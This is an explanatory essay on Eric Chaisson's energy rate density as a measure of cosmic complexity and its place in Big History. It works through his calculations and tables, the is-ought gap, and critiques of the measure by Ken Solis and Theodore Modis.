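# Energy rate density, Big History and the value of rising complexity

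## Cosmic evolution, Big History and the question of value

Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, uses it to compare galaxies, stars, plants, animals, brains, societies and engines, which no single science studies together. He writes it as Φm and treats it as a measure of complexity, by which he means the intricacy and variety of a system's interconnected parts. By his figures, systems that appeared later in the roughly 14 billion years since the Big Bang have tended to have higher values. He uses the term "cosmic evolution" for the long history of change behind this rise. Historians who teach the past from the Big Bang to the present as one story call their subject Big History, and they too tell it largely as a story of growing complexity.

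Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, estimates that about 2 ergs of energy per second flow through each gram of the Sun (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), about 150,000 through each gram of human brain, and about 27 million through each gram of a Boeing 747. The Sun's total output is far greater than any aircraft's, but the Sun is so massive that very little energy passes through each gram. In *Cosmic Evolution – More Than Big History by Another Name*, Chaisson writes that, at the top of the ranking by energy rate density, brains are more complex than bodies, societies more complex than individual humans, and machines more complex than societies.

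Chaisson accepts that ranking things by energy rate density (Φm) can place machines above animals. Jet aircraft, he writes, "may well be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammalian being", though he adds that Φm has no established link to intelligence. He does not say there that the jet is worth more than the mammal. But people routinely call complex things "higher" or "more advanced", and can easily go on to call them "better". If the ranking is right, does anything follow about what these things are worth?

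### Two histories of everything

Chaisson trained as an experimental physicist. In the mid-1970s he and the astrophysicist George Field started a course on cosmic evolution at Harvard, where Harlow Shapley and then Carl Sagan had taught earlier versions. His book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) quantified an account he had previously given only in words. Solis (2024), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, calls the book arguably one of the original "core" texts of Big History, though Chaisson regards Big History as one part of cosmic evolution.

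David Christian, a historian of Russia, began teaching Big History at Macquarie University in Sydney in 1989. According to Hughes-Warrington (2005), in *Big History*, he coined the name in a 1991 article. He published *Maps of Time* in 2004 and later co-founded the Big History Project with Bill Gates, which offers free online courses to high schools. Christian (2015), in *We Need A Modern Origin Story*, traces the idea to the Cold War. While teaching Russian history, he came to feel that he was implicitly telling students that humanity divides into competing tribes. He wanted a history of humanity instead, which meant covering the Stone Age, then human evolution, the origin of life, geology and astronomy. He stopped at the Big Bang because he knew of no hard data about anything earlier.

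Energy linked the two projects. In *What is Big History?*, Christian says that by 2001 Chaisson had taught astronomers' versions of the subject for more than twenty years. According to an account by one of the Amsterdam teachers in the P2P Foundation's *Emergence of a General Theory of Big History*, Chaisson lectured to the Big History course in Amsterdam in 2000, and Christian then used part of his approach in *Maps of Time*. Christian organises his version of the story into chapter-like "thresholds". Bain's *An Introduction to Big History*, written for school students, describes these as moments when the right ingredients under the right conditions produce something new and more complex. Christian builds the narrative on rising complexity, flows of energy and the growth of information, above all through what he calls collective learning, the human ability to share knowledge and accumulate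 it across generations.

They disagree about whose story it is. "It is a story about us," Christian, in *The Ninth Threshold*, tells students. Chaisson (2014), in *Big History's Risk and Challenge*, replies that the story would unfold just the same if humans did not exist. He imagines a film that gives each billion years one minute of screen time, so that people turn up in the last second. Then he counts the chapters of the textbook that Christian wrote with Cynthia Stokes Brown and Craig Benjamin: ten cover the last 0.05 percent of the time, and three cover the rest. (He is pleased, all the same, that the book uses his ranking as a main theme.)

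A second dispute matters more for questions of value. Some big historians hold that the complexity of societies and machines differs in kind from that of stars and animals, because people construct it. Chaisson argues that humans and everything they build are part of nature, and that the same measure must apply throughout nature. He therefore puts the jet and the brain on the same graph.

Chaisson also asks why so many advocates of Big History attach "purpose", "progress" and "meaning" to natural events, words that he thinks add nothing to an objective understanding of the universe. Christian calls the same story "full of meaning". They disagree less than it sounds, since Christian also describes a universe without a creator or teleology (a goal towards which it moves). He mostly means that the story gives students a sense of place, because they learn what they are part of and how it came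 about. A person can have that sense without thinking that later stages of the universe's history are better than earlier ones.

Still, it is easy to slip from description into evaluation. In *The Ninth Threshold*, Christian describes the things that appeared after the Big Bang as "more-complex and more-interesting", and "interesting" is mild praise. *The Problem with the Concept of Complexity* lists the same difficulty as one of four reasons why Big History has found limited acceptance among academics. According to the article, complexity may be an objective indicator of change, but it is closely tied to contested ideas of human progress.

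### How order grows while entropy rises

An old objection to any account of growing complexity is that physics seems to forbid it. Entropy is, loosely, a measure of disorder. More exactly, it measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles would look the same from outside. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, does not fall. Disorderly arrangements vastly outnumber orderly ones, so a system left to itself tends towards them. Chaisson (2009), in *Cosmic Evolution*, a chapter for a NASA collection, gives the example of a neglected house, where the lawn grows wild, the stove gets greasy and the roof leaks.

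But the law applies to total entropy, so an open system, one that exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, can lose entropy as long as the surroundings gain at least as much. When a body at absolute temperature T takes in or gives up an amount of heat Q, its entropy changes by Q/T. Suppose a refrigerator draws 275 joules of heat out of food at 275 kelvin (about 2 °C). The food's entropy falls by 275/275, or 1 joule per kelvin. If the motor uses 100 joules of electricity to do this, all 375 joules end up as heat in the kitchen. At 295 kelvin (about 22 °C), the kitchen's entropy rises by 375/295, or about 1.27 joules per kelvin. The food has become more orderly, but the total entropy of the food and kitchen has risen by about 0.27 joules per kelvin.

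Without the electricity, the kitchen would receive only 275 joules and its entropy would rise by only 0.93. Total entropy would then fall, which the second law rules out, so a refrigerator needs a power supply.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. In the example, all 100 joules of electricity still exist after the motor has used them, but as heat in the lukewarm air behind the appliance, where they can do hardly any work. For a system at fixed temperature and volume, physicists write free energy as F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. An open system keeps its order by taking in free energy and giving off energy in a less useful form. By Chaisson's figures, an average adult takes in about 130 watts as food and gives off the same amount as body heat. A star does something similar with its own fuel. Gravity packs a thin cloud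 of gas into a hot, layered ball, and the light that escapes into cold space carries away more entropy than the gas has lost.

That cold space matters because energy flows only where there is a difference to drive it. The early universe had almost the same temperature everywhere. Chaisson argues that cosmic expansion broke this balance and eventually left hot stars surrounded by cold space, with free energy flowing from the stars into the space around them.

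A flow of energy can also create order. Chaisson draws here on the chemist Ilya Prigogine. In a pan of water over a very low flame, small random disturbances appear and fade. If the flame is turned up past a certain point, energy arrives faster than the disturbances can die away. Some grow, and the water settles into steady circulating cells that last as long as the heating.

This argument answers the objection, since nothing in the second law prevents galaxies, animals or cities from forming, but it does not show that complexity had to grow. Thermodynamics, as Chaisson puts it, "specifies what can happen not what necessarily will happen". Order needs a flow of energy, but the size of the flow does not therefore measure the amount of order. For example, a refrigerator may draw twice the current of another because it has a bad seal, not because it keeps its contents twice as ordered.

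### From facts to values

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, from intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake. A dentist's drill has only instrumental value, while most people would say that freedom from toothache has intrinsic value. The 747 looks much more like the drill. It is useful for carrying people across oceans, and an airline would gladly replace it with an aircraft that did the same job with half the energy flowing through each gram, so its high Φm is closer to a drawback than an achievement.

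Anyone who says that complexity is good has to say whether its value is instrumental or intrinsic. If it is instrumental, complexity must reliably produce something else that is good. If it is intrinsic, the useful effects of complex things are irrelevant, and the defender has to argue that complexity would be worth having even if it benefited nobody.

David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that the history itself can supply the argument. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, the fact that a drug will cure a patient does not by itself imply that a doctor ought to give it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the doctor ought to cure the patient. John Searle argued in 1964 that the gap is not absolute, because if Jones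 has promised to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay. Even if Searle was right, promising is a human practice with obligations built into it, unlike the flow of energy through a gram of matter.

Defining "good" as "complex" does not close the gap. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903), with what is now known as the open question argument. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good. If the two words meant the same thing, that question would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The argument also applies to "more complex", since a new nerve agent may be more complex than an old one and we can still sensibly ask whether it is better. One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who linked better conduct with more evolved conduct, and whom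 Chaisson lists among the forerunners of cosmic evolution.

A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might conceivably turn out to be some form of complexity in the same way. But chemists had to produce evidence about water, and anyone who identifies goodness with complexity likewise needs an argument that goes beyond the definitions of the words.

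The missing piece in such reasoning is a bridge premise, the evaluative premise that an argument needs to pass from facts about the world to a claim about what is good or what ought to be done. It is easiest to see when the argument is set out in full:

1. A jet aircraft has a higher energy rate density than a human brain.
2. Whatever has a higher energy rate density is worth more.
3. So a jet aircraft is worth more than a human brain.

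The conclusion follows from the premises, but measurement supports only the first one. The conclusion also depends on the bridge premise, which no instrument can test. People can still test it by asking what reasons support it and whether they can accept its implications. Most would rather give up the premise than accept this conclusion.

Every argument for doing something has a bridge premise, so having one is not a flaw. Leaving it unstated is a problem, because the same remark about rising complexity can rest on very different premises. One is that more complex things are worth more, which implies a ranking between a person and a machine. Another is that a universe with more complexity is better, which might instead favor keeping both. A third is that we ought to help along whatever trend history shows. This premise is not really about complexity, and it would require us to promote simplicity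 if that were the trend.

### Four separate questions

Drawing a conclusion about value from Chaisson's numbers means answering four questions that require different kinds of evidence.

- **Is the number well defined?** Someone has to decide where a system ends, which energy counts as flowing through it and which mass to divide by. If equally reasonable choices put the same system in very different places, the ranking reflects the choices.
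- **Does it measure complexity?** A precise number can still be a precise measure of something else. To find out, one has to compare Φm with other measures, and with cases where a thing gains energy flow without gaining any organization.
- **Does complexity rise?** This is a question about history, and the answer may depend on whether one looks at the most complex thing in existence, the average thing or the total.
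- **Is more complexity better?** Here the evidence runs out and the bridge premise has to stand on its own reasons.

The answers are independent of one another. If Φm turned out to be a poor measure of complexity, complexity might still have risen by some better measure, and it might still be worth caring about. Even if Φm were a perfect measure and had risen without interruption since the Big Bang, that would not settle whether complexity is valuable. Entropy has been rising for just as long, and few people see that as a reason to increase it.

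## How energy rate density is defined and calculated

Energy rate density (Φm) is the power flowing through a system (P) divided by the system's mass (m), or Φm = P / m. Chaisson measures power in ergs per second and mass in grams. A watt is 10 million ergs per second and a kilogram is 1,000 grams, so 1 watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg/s/g. For example, a 2-kilogram device that draws 20 watts has a Φm of 10 watts per kilogram, or 100,000 erg/s/g.

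Several sciences already use this quantity under other names. Biologists call it the specific metabolic rate, engineers call it the power-to-weight ratio, and astronomers use its inverse, the mass-to-light ratio of a galaxy. Chaisson puts them all on one scale. In principle he counts only free energy, but in practice he uses whatever power figure is available in each field: the light a star gives off, the food an animal burns, the sunlight a plant stores as sugar, or the fuel use or rated output of an engine.

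### Why energy, and why per gram

Total energy flow is a poor guide to complexity because it depends so heavily on size. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, points out that far more energy flows through a star than through an amoeba, although he takes it as certain that any living thing is more complex than any lifeless one. Dividing energy flow by mass ranks the amoeba above the star.

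Chaisson starts with a judgment about which things are more complex, then picks a quantity that agrees with it. Because he chose the measure to rank living things above stars, that ranking cannot also count as evidence for the measure. Cases he had not ranked in advance, such as different groups of plants, are a better test.

In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, Chaisson (2011) explains that he based his complexity metric on energy largely because he can define it, measure it and state its units. The main alternatives are information content (roughly, how much data it takes to describe a system) and entropy production (how fast a system creates disorder). He finds both too abstract and too hard to measure across such different systems. He also argues that information may help to describe some systems, but that every system needs energy to form and keep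 running.

Chaisson's best examples come from biology. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, while a lungfish's has about 133 billion. Humans have about 22,300 genes, a banana about 37,000 and an apple about 57,000. He concludes that such counts are faulty markers of complexity. This is a fair argument against counting genes, but it does not rule out subtler measures of information, and it again assumes we already know that a person is more complex than a banana. Chaisson grants that better measures may exist for physical, biological or cultural systems taken separately, but claims that no other single quantity seems able to cover them all.

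### Three worked calculations

The Sun is the simplest case. It gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second (a 4 followed by 33 zeros) and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams:

4 × 10³³ erg/s ÷ 2 × 10³³ g = 2 erg/s/g

The Sun's energy rate density is 0.0002 watts per kilogram, averaged over its whole mass, although the fusion that releases the energy happens only near the center.

For a person, the energy comes from food. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*, assumes a 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day. A kilocalorie is 4.2 × 10¹⁰ ergs, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

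- **Energy per day:** 2,700 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁴ erg
- **Power:** 1.13 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ erg/s, or about 130 watts
- **Φm:** 1.3 × 10⁹ ÷ 70,000 g ≈ 19,000 erg/s/g, which Chaisson rounds to 20,000

In 2014 he assumed a 65-kilogram adult on 2,800 kilocalories instead, which gives about 21,000 and rounds to the same value. Activity makes a much bigger difference. By his figures, an adult who is fasting and lying still has a Φm of about 12,000, and one riding a bicycle about 200,000. The brain's value is calculated the same way, with about 20 watts flowing through about 1,350 grams, which gives 150,000 erg/s/g.

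For humanity, Chaisson counts all the energy that people use, including fuel and electricity, and divides it by the mass of their bodies alone. His 2014 figures are about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts) and 7.3 billion people:

- **Power per person:** 19 × 10¹² W ÷ 7.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 2,600 watts, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ erg/s
- **Φm, for an average body of 50 kilograms:** 2.6 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 50,000 g ≈ 520,000 erg/s/g

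Chaisson gives the result as 500,000. An average of 50 kilograms is reasonable for a population that includes children, while the 65 kilograms he uses for an adult would give 400,000.

Chaisson leaves out the mass of buildings, roads and vehicles when calculating the value for society, just as he leaves out clothes when calculating it for a person. He compares society to an ant colony, where he would count the ants and ignore the soil. This choice greatly affects the result, because only about 130 of each person's 2,600 watts pass through the body as food. Most of the rest flows through engines, boilers and wires, whose mass he does not count.

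### From the Milky Way to a fighter jet

Chaisson's values run from about 0.1 erg/s/g for the Milky Way to about 82 million for a modern fighter aircraft. Some values changed between papers, so the table gives the year for each value. Papers I and II are the two from 2011, in the order this section introduced them.

| System | Φm (erg/s/g) | Watts per kilogram | Chaisson's paper |
|---|---:|---:|---|
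| Milky Way, first estimate | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 2011, Paper I |
| Milky Way, without dark matter | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 2011, Paper II |
| Milky Way, with dark matter | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 2011, Paper II |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 | 2011, Paper I |
| Earth's lower atmosphere and upper ocean | 75 | 0.0075 | 2014 |
| Plants, world average | 900 | 0.09 | 2011, Paper I |
| Animals, generally | 40,000 | 4 | 2011, Paper I |
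| Human body | 20,000 | 2 | 2011, Paper II |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 | 2011, Paper II |
| Hunter-gatherers | 40,000 | 4 | 2011, Paper I |
| Hunter-gatherers, later estimate | 30,000 | 3 | 2012 |
| Early farmers | 100,000 | 10 | 2011, Paper I |
| Industrial society | 500,000 | 50 | 2011, Paper I |
| Industrial society, later estimate | 300,000 | 30 | 2014 |
| World population today | 500,000 | 50 | 2014 |
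| "Technologists" (people in the countries that use most energy) | 2,000,000 | 200 | 2011, Paper I |
| ENIAC computer, 1940s | 64,000 | 6.4 | 2012 |
| UNIVAC computer, 1950s | 95,000 | 9.5 | 2012 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 320,000 | 32 | 2012 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 200,000 | 20 | 2012 |
| MacBook laptop | 280,000 | 28 | 2012 |
| Car | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2011, Paper II |
| Boeing 747-400 | 27,000,000 | 2,700 | 2011, Paper II |
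| F-35 fighter | 82,000,000 | 8,200 | 2012 |

The Milky Way's value fell because its estimated mass grew. In the second 2011 paper, Chaisson used a light output of 30 billion Suns and a mass of 200 billion Suns, which gives a value of 0.3. He then added dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the galaxy's rotation. This raises the mass to about a trillion Suns but adds almost no light, so the value drops to 0.1 or less. The figure for industrial society fell when he replaced 2.7 kilowatts per person, the world average at the time, with 1.6.

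None of these revisions moves a galaxy above a plant, because the gap between the two is far larger than the revisions. Chaisson says that the upward trend matters more than the exact values. Comparisons between closer values are less secure. The laptop's value is less than twice the brain's, and several of the revisions change a value by about that factor or more.

The value for "animals, generally" is typical of mammals. Invertebrates make up more than 95 percent of animal species. By Chaisson's own figures, they average about 10,000 erg/s/g, and cold-blooded vertebrates average about 4,000.

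Chaisson's value for the 747, 27 million erg/s/g, doesn't match the figures he gives for its power and weight. He writes that its engines produce up to 110 megawatts and that the aircraft weighs 180 tons. Even if these are the lighter American tons, dividing the power by the weight gives about 6.7 million erg/s/g, a quarter of his value. His value follows only if each of the four engines produces 110 megawatts. If 110 megawatts is the total, the 747 still ranks well above the car, but its value is about 45 times the brain's instead of about 180 times.

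### Trends within each class

Chaisson ranks the classes and also looks for a rise in Φm within each one. The Sun is his clearest case. Its Φm was about 1 when it formed and is about 2 today. It will reach about 4 in about six billion years, when the hydrogen at the center runs out. It will then rise to about 120 when the Sun is a red giant, and perhaps to 2,000 for a short time near the end. Helium collects at the center, contracts and heats up, which makes the hydrogen around it fuse faster. The Sun loses little mass for most of this time, so Φm rises with its brightness.

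The Sun also gains structure as it ages, changing from a nearly uniform ball of gas into layers with different elements and temperatures. In this case, energy flow and organization do rise together, and the same physical process causes both. When fusion stops, the remnant's Φm falls to about 0.002. Heavier stars reach higher values. In a star with ten times the Sun's mass, Φm rises from about 600 during hydrogen fusion to about 4,000 during oxygen fusion.

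The plant figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chaisson begins with a world average: photosynthesis stores about 10²¹ ergs per second in about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ grams of living plants, which gives roughly 900 erg/s/g. This corresponds to plants' capturing about 0.1 percent of the sunlight that reaches them. For each plant group, he then scales the 900 up in proportion to the group's efficiency:

| Plant group | Sunlight captured | Φm (erg/s/g) |
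|---|---:|---:|
| Algae and other simple photosynthesizers | 0.1% | 900 |
| Evergreen trees | 0.6% | 5,500 |
| Deciduous trees | 0.8% | 7,200 |
| Herbs such as wheat and tomato | 1.5% | 13,500 |
| Tropical grasses such as maize and sugarcane | 2.5% | 22,500 |

The last column therefore adds almost no information to the one before it. The scaling also assumes that every group has the same living mass per square meter of ground, which cannot be right for both a pine forest and a wheat field. The results are inconsistent, because forests hold about nine-tenths of the plant mass behind the average of 900, yet both kinds of tree come out at six to eight times that average. Chaisson also cautions that comparing maize and sugarcane with wild plants is probably unfair, because farmers have bred these crops to be efficient.

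Among animals, energy rate density rises in one large step rather than steadily. Fish and amphibians average about 4,000 erg/s/g and reptiles about 3,000, while mammals average about 40,000 and birds about 90,000. Chaisson accepts that the data show no clear differences among the cold-blooded groups. Mammals and birds are warm-blooded, and much of the extra energy they use goes into keeping the body warm. Chaisson argues that controlling body temperature is itself a complicated task that reptiles cannot manage.

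The comparison also depends on what the animals are doing. A horse uses about 8,000 erg/s/g at rest and about 500,000 at full effort. In 2011 Chaisson listed 90,000 as the value for resting birds, but in his 2014 summary he gave the same number for birds in flight. He says he is unsure whether the published rates for birds are resting, active or some average of the two.

Engines show the strongest rise. Chaisson starts with early steam engines at about 10,000 erg/s/g and continues with Otto's engine of 1878 (40,000), Daimler's of 1899 (220,000), the Wright brothers' of 1903 (1 million) and the first jet engines of the Second World War (10 million). His next figure, 23 million for the Boeing 707 of 1959, is for a whole aircraft rather than an engine. The engine values rose because engineers wanted more power from less metal, especially in aircraft engines.

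Chaisson reports that the energy rate density of American cars rose from 610,000 in 1978 to 910,000 in 2004. He bases these figures on rated horsepower, which is the most an engine can deliver rather than what it delivers in ordinary driving. His general value of 1 million for a car is instead based on fuel use, assuming the car runs for six hours a day. Averaging the same fuel use over 24 hours gives about 300,000.

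Chaisson's energy rate densities for five generations of American fighter jets rise from 26 million for the F-86 Sabre of the late 1940s, through 47, 57 and 61 million, to 82 million for the F-35. He calculates them by converting each newton of thrust into 500 watts. Power is force multiplied by speed, so this conversion assumes the aircraft flies at 500 meters per second, about one and a half times the speed of sound at sea level. The F-86 was subsonic, so its figure is too high. The series actually measures thrust per unit of weight, which did improve with each generation.

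Chaisson's values for computers do not rise steadily. They increased fivefold from ENIAC to the Cray-1, but the 1990 desktop and the later laptop both fall below the Cray. Yet Chaisson says the laptop virtually equals early supercomputers in capability and speed, and it uses 60 watts, compared with 22 kilowatts for each Cray cabinet. Because mass fell along with power, Φm barely reflects this large improvement.

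### The optimum range

Chaisson proposes that every kind of system has an optimum range of Φm, below which it gets too little energy and above which it breaks down, so more energy is not always better. A contracting gas cloud needs enough energy to start fusion and become a star, but too much will blow the star apart. He also gives the example of an egg, which gains slightly more structure when boiling links its proteins but loses its structure when smashed on the pavement.

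The range differs between kinds of system. Chaisson gives a figure of 500,000 erg/s/g for humanity, but notes that this would fry a human body if it all went through the flesh. Endurance athletes reach that level only for short periods. Big historians call a similar idea "Goldilocks conditions", and Chaisson complains that they have given a fairy-tale name to a principle he had already stated in terms of energy.

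The idea of a range lets Chaisson explain collapse as well as growth, but testing it requires knowing the range before seeing which systems survive. Physicists can come close to this for stars. Helium starts to fuse at about 100 million kelvin and carbon at about 600 million, and physicists can calculate that the Sun is too light to reach the higher temperature. For societies, Chaisson mentions cities that go bankrupt because they cannot manage their energy supply, but he gives no upper or lower limit that would have identified them beforehand. Without such limits, people can blame any collapse on too much or too little energy after it has happened.

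### Selection for energy flow

Chaisson's second proposal, in the first 2011 paper, suggests that energy flow per gram may itself be the trait that natural selection most often favors among systems of the same kind. Flowering plants, for example, grow faster and need more nutrients than conifers and their relatives, which they largely displaced. Early humans who cooked got more energy from the same food and could support larger brains. On farms, steam engines and then gas engines replaced horses and mules.

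He extends selection to stars as well. The most massive ones make heavy elements and then explode, and the shock waves can trigger new stars to form from the enriched gas. The Sun will never do this, so he says it is due for "nonrandom elimination". But stars have no genes and do not compete, as he acknowledges, so the idea lacks most of what makes selection an explanation in biology. The comparison is also odd because the stars that selection supposedly favors last about 50 million years, while the Sun lasts more than ten billion.

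Even among living things, Chaisson's review contains many cases that do not fit a general pressure towards higher Φm. Desert mammals have unusually low metabolic rates because food and water are scarce. Cacti grow slowly and photosynthesize very inefficiently, but they save water. Penguins probably gave up flying because it used too much energy. He also remarks that simpler systems usually survive best, and that microbes and dwarf stars far outnumber advanced civilizations. All this fits the more modest claim that selection favors higher energy use when the energy is available and using it brings some advantage.

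High energy use may also be a side effect of a useful trait rather than what selection favors. Maize and sugarcane use C4 photosynthesis, which evolved independently at least 45 times. Chaisson says it probably arose because it helped plants cope with hot droughts, low carbon dioxide or open, treeless land. Any of these would explain its success without selection for energy per gram itself.

Chaisson contrasts his view with that of Alfred Lotka, who argued in the 1920s that evolution tends to maximize the total flow of energy through living systems, an idea ecologists later called the maximum power principle. One difference is that Chaisson considers energy flow per gram rather than the total. If a forest doubles its living mass and each gram still uses energy at the same rate, the total flow doubles but Φm stays the same.

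Energy rate density can fall as total energy use rises. Among mammals, by Chaisson's figures, energy use per gram scales roughly as body mass to the power −0.2. An elephant a million times heavier than a mouse would therefore use about a sixteenth as much energy per gram, but about 60,000 times as much in total.

The other difference is that Lotka's principle involves a maximum, while Chaisson describes a range. He finds no sign in his data that systems maximize or minimize energy flow, only that the ones that last keep it within bounds. Lotka's principle implies that when there is energy to spare, the arrangement that uses more of it should win. That is a bolder prediction than Chaisson's, which allows either arrangement to win as long as both stay within their range. His account also implies that a rise in Φm can harm the system in which it happens.

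## Whether energy rate density measures complexity

Chaisson's numbers could measure energy flow accurately and still reveal little about complexity, just as a household electricity meter doesn't show how intricate the appliances are. Ken Solis, a physician, argues in detail against the measure in the *Journal of Big History*. He admires Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution* and still thinks big historians should read it, but he argues that Chaisson never shows in it that energy rate density (Φm) tracks complexity. Chaisson's main replies date from 2014 and answer earlier critics, but they address many of the same objections.

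### What counts as complex

Solis thinks that Chaisson's definition of complexity, the intricacy and variety of a system's interconnected parts, lets in too much. From the literature on complex systems he collects seven usual marks of one:

- many interacting parts
- constant change
- a structure somewhere between rigid order and disorder
- emergence, meaning behavior that one would not predict from the parts
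- self-organization
- outcomes out of proportion to their causes
- the ability to adapt

He suggests counting a system as complex if most specialists agree that it has at least five marks of complexity. Cars, aircraft and computer chips have many interacting parts but, in his view, none of the other marks.

Solis assesses Chaisson's definition using two terms from medical testing. A sensitive test detects nearly everyone who is ill, and a specific test rarely gives a positive result for someone who is healthy. He scores the definition at 100 percent for sensitivity but only about 20 percent for specificity. Of the five kinds of thing in the book that Solis would not call complex systems, Chaisson excludes only human activities such as sewing, and counts hydrothermal vents, cars, aircraft and chips as complex.

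A percentage based on five cases, all picked by the critic, doesn't mean much. A loose definition also doesn't necessarily spoil a measure of degree, since a measure can apply to very different things, as a thermometer works on both ice and soup. The problem is that Φm gives aircraft and chips the highest scores. Including them would do no harm if their scores were low.

Solis also overstates his case against machines. He argues that if they had true emergence, engineers would be surprised when a new jet flew. But emergence need not involve surprise. An aircraft can fly although no single part of it can, and engineers calculate this in advance. Still, unlike an aircraft, a bacterium builds and repairs itself.

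### A measure with no outside check

Solis thinks that Chaisson's argument is circular, like claiming that a blood test detects every heart attack while using the same test to decide who has had one. He grants that complexity has no accepted test, and compares it to lupus, which doctors diagnose from a combination of signs because no single test is conclusive. But he thinks a new measure of complexity should therefore be compared with several others. The physicist Seth Lloyd, who has listed more than 40, thanked Solis for telling him about Chaisson's.

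Galaxies show the problem well. The Milky Way's Φm is between 0.1 and 0.5 erg/s/g, depending on the estimate, and the Sun's is 2. Yet the Milky Way contains the Sun, about 100 billion other stars, clouds of gas, planets and human civilization. Chaisson once wrote that the Milky Way was as complex as the life in a tide pool or a tropical forest. By 2014 he had withdrawn this as a subjective impression, and he now considers galaxies probably simpler than most stars.

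He does give reasons that don't depend on Φm. Collisions leave galaxies ragged and disordered, and surveys suggest that a normal galaxy's form may depend mostly on its mass. These are fair points about a galaxy's large-scale shape, but they don't explain how the galaxy could be simpler than one of its own parts.

Solis tries to defend the ranking by pointing out that red dwarfs, which make up 75 to 80 percent of the galaxy's stars, have a Φm of only about 0.1. That puts the typical star below Chaisson's 2001 value of 0.5 for galaxies. But Chaisson's later value for the Milky Way is also about 0.1, so this defense no longer works.

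The difficulty goes beyond galaxies, because it follows from the arithmetic. For a whole made of two parts, with power P and mass m:

Φm = (P₁ + P₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

This is an average of the parts' own values, weighted by their mass, and an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it. So a whole can never rank above its most energetic part. (If the same energy passes through both parts in turn, the whole ranks lower still, because adding the two powers would count that energy twice.)

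If Φm measures complexity, a person is less complex than their brain. In Chaisson's figures for an adult, the brain uses 20 of the body's 130 watts and makes up 1.35 of its 65 kilograms, which gives it a Φm of 150,000. The whole body's Φm is 20,000, and that of the body without the brain is about 17,000.

The heart has a higher energy rate density than the brain. Chaisson puts the heart's power at 15 watts, and an adult heart weighs about 300 grams, so its Φm is about 500,000, more than three times the brain's. He does not give this figure, but he accepts that hearts and digestive tracts come out about as complex as brains, "perhaps rightly so", because we die without them. But something can be vital without being complex, as water is.

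In *How Big History Works*, the big historian Fred Spier cites Chaisson's book for the idea that a system is more complex when the whole differs more from the sum of its parts. Φm cannot measure this difference. Chaisson thinks it can, and points out that society's value of 500,000 is far above a single person's. But he gets this value only by counting the power that flows through society's machines and leaving out their mass.

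### Bacteria and averages

Some of the most awkward values for Chaisson come from his own book. According to Solis, the book gives *Azotobacter*, a common soil bacterium, a Φm of up to 10 million erg/s/g. The gut bacterium *E. coli* reaches 1 million, *Paramecium*, a larger single-celled organism, 10,000, and the average plant 900. Gram for gram, *Azotobacter* can use energy about 11,000 times as fast as a plant and nearly 70 times as fast as a human brain. Bacteria in places with little food may have a value of only about 1, less than the Sun's. Values for bacteria therefore span roughly the whole range between the Sun's and a Boeing 747's.

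Chaisson explains *Azotobacter*'s high value by its ability, when food runs out, to turn into a spore that uses very little energy. He adds that small organisms have a lot of surface for their volume, and that a single cell has to do everything for itself. Solis replies that *E. coli* and *Paramecium* reach high values without forming spores, while plants can lie dormant as seeds. Even if Chaisson's explanations are right, the bacterium's score comes mostly from its size and way of life rather than its complexity.

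Specialization can also lower energy rate density (Φm). In his 2014 review, Chaisson suggests that the largest animals use slightly less energy per gram because their cells are more specialized and therefore more efficient. Biologists often treat specialized cells as a sign of complexity, so a more complex body would have a lower Φm in this case. Growth also affects the measure. A newborn's brain has a Φm several times an adult's, and Chaisson points out that many things, including the Earth, need more energy while they are forming than they do later. His explanation is reasonable, but it means that a high Φm can indicate growth rather than complexity.

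His general answer is that such cases are outliers and that only the averages for broad classes matter. He writes that "no useful investigation can proceed if it must justify every rarity". He says that people vary too, from short jockeys to tall footballers. This is a good answer for a desert mammal with an unusually slow metabolism, but not for bacteria. Bacteria are among the most common living things, and their values differ by a factor of ten million, while adults' heights rarely differ by even a factor of two.

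An average Φm also depends on the period it covers. A black bear's Φm can exceed 100,000 while it fattens up in the fall and is orders of magnitude lower while it hibernates, although its organs and cells are much the same in both seasons.

Solis suspects that Φm rises on average from stars to bacteria to larger organisms, but he says that testing this would require sampling many systems at each level. If he is right, Φm is a rough guide to the complexity of very broad classes. It would still not help in comparing a particular bacterium with a particular tree, or a jet with a mammal.

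### Violins, bicycles and coal

Theodore Modis, who has spent most of his career studying S-shaped growth curves, commented on Chaisson's 2012 chapter in the same book. He called Φm the best attempt at a rigorous measure of complexity he had seen. But he wrote that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin, or that a jet engine is 1,000 times as complex as a mammal. Chaisson gives 200,000 erg/s/g for cycling and 50,000 for the violin, so the first ratio should be four. Modis is about right on the jet, since the 747's value is roughly 700 times that of a typical mammal.

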